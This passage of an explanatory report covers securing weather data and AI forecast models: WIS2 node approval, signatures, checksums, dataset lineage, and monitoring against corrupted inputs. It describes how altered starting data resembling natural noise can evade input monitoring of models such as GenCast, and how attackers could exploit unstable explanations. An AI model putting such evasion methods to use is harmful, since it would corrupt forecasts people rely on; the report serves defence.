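WIS2 controls who may join more strictly than it checks individual messages. In its guide, WMO requires a country's permanent representative to approve each node, and a regional centre then tests it. The listed tests cover the format of notices and whether the servers work. Global Brokers log in with a username and password that operators "should not" treat as secret, but a node can accept connections only from the brokers' fixed internet addresses. These measures make it hard for a stranger to register a false weather service but offer less protection if an intruder takes over a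 genuine one.

WMO's binding manual sets a higher goal, requiring the assessment of new centres to establish whether their data fully satisfy the requirements for "security, authenticity, and reliability". But the guide's list of tests doesn't explain how an assessor should establish authenticity. A draft for the pilot phase was stricter about encryption, making it compulsory between Global Brokers and Global Caches, according to WMO's *Technical Specifications for WIS 2 Global Infrastructure Nodes*.

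A weather service could add a signature today, because the standard permits extra fields. Size isn't a serious obstacle. A notice can be up to 8,192 bytes long, including up to 4,096 bytes of data. A common modern signature takes 88 characters as text, the same as a SHA-512 checksum. A signature designed to resist future quantum computers takes about 3,200 characters, which would leave roughly 900 bytes for everything else in a notice of maximum length that carries the maximum amount of data.

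A Global Cache issues its own notice for the copy it holds, so a signature on the original notice may not reach the user. A signature on the data would remain valid after copying but not after conversion to another format, and some readings still pass through the old telecommunication system. Weather services would also have to protect private keys, replace stolen ones and renew expired ones. If forecasting centres rejected every reading signed with an expired key, an administrative mistake could remove a whole country's readings from the analysis. It would be safer at first to flag such readings and keep using them.

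In the forum thread *How are Signatures/Provenance/Integrity handled?*, WMO's developers discuss the problem for aviation weather reports. One contributor says that the format has not reached that stage and mentions implementation problems with an existing signing method. The contributor sees more promise in a distributed ledger, a record that several organisations hold jointly so that none can change it unnoticed. However, a ledger would not correct a reading that was false when it was recorded. The contributor adds that aviation reports travel over a closed network, which gives some assurance to users connected to it but not to those who receive the reports second-hand. The case for signatures is stronger for WIS2 because it relies mainly on the public internet.

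### Versions, lineage and copies

Once data reach an archive, users need to know which version they have. Anemoi, an open-source toolkit that ECMWF develops with European weather services and uses for AIFS, records much of a dataset's history automatically. A developer writes a recipe that lists the source, variables, dates and grid. The software uses the recipe to build the training dataset and stores the two together. The usual naming scheme for datasets includes the years covered and a version number. The file for a trained model contains details of its data and software.

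Such records can show which models a fault could have affected. Moldovan and colleagues report that AIFS 0.2.1 was trained on data up to 2020 and version 1.1 on data up to 2022. The faulty preliminary ERA5 files from late 2021 therefore can't have affected version 0.2.1. The dates alone don't show whether they affected version 1.1, because ECMWF later replaced those files under the same name. A checksum for each training file, stored with the model, would show which version of the file the developers used.

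The computing needed to retrain a model after a fault is found need not be expensive. The full training of AIFS 1.1 took about three days. It processed 16 examples at a time, with each copy of the model spread over four graphics processors, which implies 64 processors if each copy handled one example. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the computing would cost about $9,200. Testing the new model and preparing its users would probably take much more time and money. A centre can't start any of this work until it knows which model to retrain.

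Independent copies protect against loss, and can reveal alteration if someone compares them. Schwägerl describes plans to keep copies of American climate simulations in Hamburg. A full copy can take up petabytes, while SHA-512 checksums for a million files take up only 64 megabytes. An outside institution could hold just the checksums, which would show whether a file had changed but couldn't restore it.

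The exchange system keeps copies of data mainly for speed, and a Global Cache must keep them for only 24 hours before it may delete them. The caches may therefore no longer have held the April readings when the Paris prosecutor's office opened its investigation on 4 May. WIS2 keeps a longer record of dataset descriptions, because a central catalogue must publish an archive of all valid descriptions every day. Anyone who saves these archives can find out when a description changed.

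### Defences at the model

A forecasting centre can also check the data for signs of corruption just before they enter a model. Mahendran and colleagues suggest searching for outliers and missing values, comparing each analysis with earlier ones, and checking local values against their surroundings. One statistical method they list, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest difference between two distributions. If 40% of temperatures are normally below 10 °C but 55% are today, that difference is at least 15 percentage points.

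This test ignores where values occur, so its result would stay the same if the temperatures of two regions were swapped. More generally, monitoring has trouble detecting alterations that resemble normal errors. In simulations with GenCast, a test for extra noise caught at most about 3% of the smallest effective changes. Adding tests produces more false alarms. If a centre tests 100 quantities four times a day, and each test wrongly flags 1% of clean data, staff will get four false alarms a day on average.

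Checks on the forecast itself can also miss problems with the data. AIFS 1.1 has a final layer that prevents physically impossible results, such as negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues found that this improved rainfall forecasts. But the layer would also keep impossible values out of a forecast made from corrupted data, so their absence is weak evidence that the data were sound.

Comparing an AI forecast with a physics-based one is already routine, but both may start from the same analysis, as ECMWF's do. A centre could learn more by running each model twice, once from ECMWF's analysis and once from NOAA's. Disagreement is more likely to come from the starting data if the forecast changes mainly with the analysis, and from the models if it changes mainly with the model. An AI model tuned on one centre's analyses may perform worse with another's, so the centre running the test would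 first have to learn what differences are normal. A fault in observations that both ECMWF and NOAA use could also affect all four forecasts.

Using several AI models makes deliberate manipulation harder, because one change to the data has to distort all their forecasts. Mahendran and colleagues think that in some cases no change small enough to pass as natural noise could do this. The protection is weaker if the models share training data or respond to the same real instability in the atmosphere. A wide spread between the models' forecasts can also mean that the weather is hard to predict.

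Training for robustness is meant to make the model itself less sensitive to changes in its input. Developers add altered examples to the training data and teach the model to give the right answer anyway. The method works for some image recognition, where a sticker on a shirt shouldn't stop a car from detecting a person. In weather, a small difference at the start can determine whether a storm forms, and a model trained to ignore such differences may miss the storm. Mahendran and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where a model reacts strongly to a change that should not matter. They also warn that it could reduce accuracy elsewhere and would need a lot of computing.

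Kuglitsch and colleagues also recommend robustness tools and tools that explain a model's output by showing which inputs affected it most. Such an explanation could direct staff to a suspicious satellite channel. But Mahendran and colleagues note that small changes in the input can greatly change the explanation while leaving the forecast almost the same, and that an attacker could exploit this.

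Centres can test their defences by having a team attack them under controlled conditions. Mahendran and colleagues favour such tests partly because no standard benchmarks exist for these attacks. A failed attack doesn't prove that a system is safe, since another team might have succeeded.

### Matching safeguards to failures

| Failure | Most useful safeguards | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
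| Interference with an instrument | Guarding, neighbouring stations | Small changes, especially at remote stations |
| False satellite-navigation position | Authenticated signals, direction of the balloon's transmission | Rebroadcast signals in the first case, errors along the same line of sight in the second |
| File damaged during download | Checksum | Damage that occurred before the sender calculated it |
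| Reading altered on the way | Digital signature | Changes made before signing, or with a stolen key |
| Missing readings | Monitoring, other instruments | Monitoring can't recover the lost measurement |
| Undocumented change at a station | Station records, long comparisons with neighbours | Small or recent changes |
| Altered copy of an archive | Checksums or copies held elsewhere | Errors already in the original |
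| Altered starting data | Input monitoring, forecasts from separate analyses | Changes that resemble natural errors, faults shared by both analyses |

Checksums and encrypted connections are the easiest improvements to make now, because WIS2 already supports them, but they would not have prevented any of the known cases of interference with instruments. Better comparisons between neighbouring stations, and protection at the few stations where money depends on the readings, would probably do more against such interference.

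### Openness and security

Weather forecasting depends on open data, and WMO's policy makes core observations free and unrestricted. Signatures and checksums fit this policy because they let anyone verify the data without restricting access to it. Openness also helped expose the Paris spikes, since enthusiasts and traders outside Météo-France could see the readings.

It is harder to decide whether to publish details of models and quality control. Mahendran and colleagues note that the simulated attack on GenCast required such details. They don't consider publication a serious problem in itself, because an attacker would usually still have to break into a system to alter the data. Secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from finding faults, and accidental faults in the archive are far better documented than attacks on it. A reasonable compromise is to publish data, models and general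 methods, while keeping passwords, private keys and the details of physical security secret.

### Who pays

In an older paper on the exchange system, WMO makes each member state's own organisation responsible for computer security. Countries then have too little reason to spend on it, because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that securing a remote station costs $5,000 a year. Securing it brings yearly benefits worth $1,000 to its own country and $100 to each of WMO's other 192 members, or $20,200 in total. The spending is worthwhile for the world, but the country would lose $4,000 a year by paying for it alone.

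WMO offers countries a free program for running a WIS2 node, so adding digital signatures to it would save many weather services the cost of writing their own signing software. The United Nations fund that helps poor countries run weather stations could also pay for security, though this would leave less money for balloons and spare parts.

When private contracts create the motive for tampering, there is a good case for charging the companies that profit from those contracts. A betting platform or insurer that relies on a public thermometer could help pay to protect it, or could settle contracts on the middle value from three stations, which costs almost nothing. Governments might use security budgets to counter threats from hostile states. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) describes data corruption as a potential military strategy with serious implications for civilian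 data.

### Legal duties

According to Mahendran and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing weather warnings is a matter for sovereign states. The Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, along with measures against poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that forecasting centres adopt similar rules through voluntary codes of conduct. A system that uses forecasts can fall under the Act even if the forecast model doesn't. For example, AI used as a safety component in managing the electricity supply can count as high-risk.

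Cybersecurity law may apply more directly. The EU's NIS2 directive covers many central government bodies and operators of ground equipment for space services. These organisations must manage cyber risks and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. National law partly determines whether the directive covers a particular weather service.

WMO's rules are less binding on its members. The WMO Convention requires members to do their utmost to carry out WMO's decisions, but a country that finds a technical requirement impracticable can decline to apply it if it explains why. WMO's *Part VI. Information Management* says, in draft wording, that centres "should" take part in a common process for responding to security incidents as far as national rules permit.

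Criminal law can punish interference after it happens, as it did in the Chinese air-quality cases. American law makes it a crime to publish a counterfeit forecast in the name of the national weather service, punishable by up to 90 days in jail. That offence concerns a false claim about who issued the forecast, so it wouldn't cover a genuine forecast made from altered observations.

Tampering with a thermometer by heating it might not trigger a duty to report a cyber incident, because nobody has broken into a computer. Kuglitsch and colleagues want people to report any anomaly along the whole chain, from the station operator to those who act on the forecast. Weather services can already send part of that warning through WIS2 by issuing an update or deletion notice for a faulty reading. If the notice arrives after the analysis is complete, the forecasting centre has to decide whether to rerun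 the analysis and tell users that a forecast they already have may be wrong.
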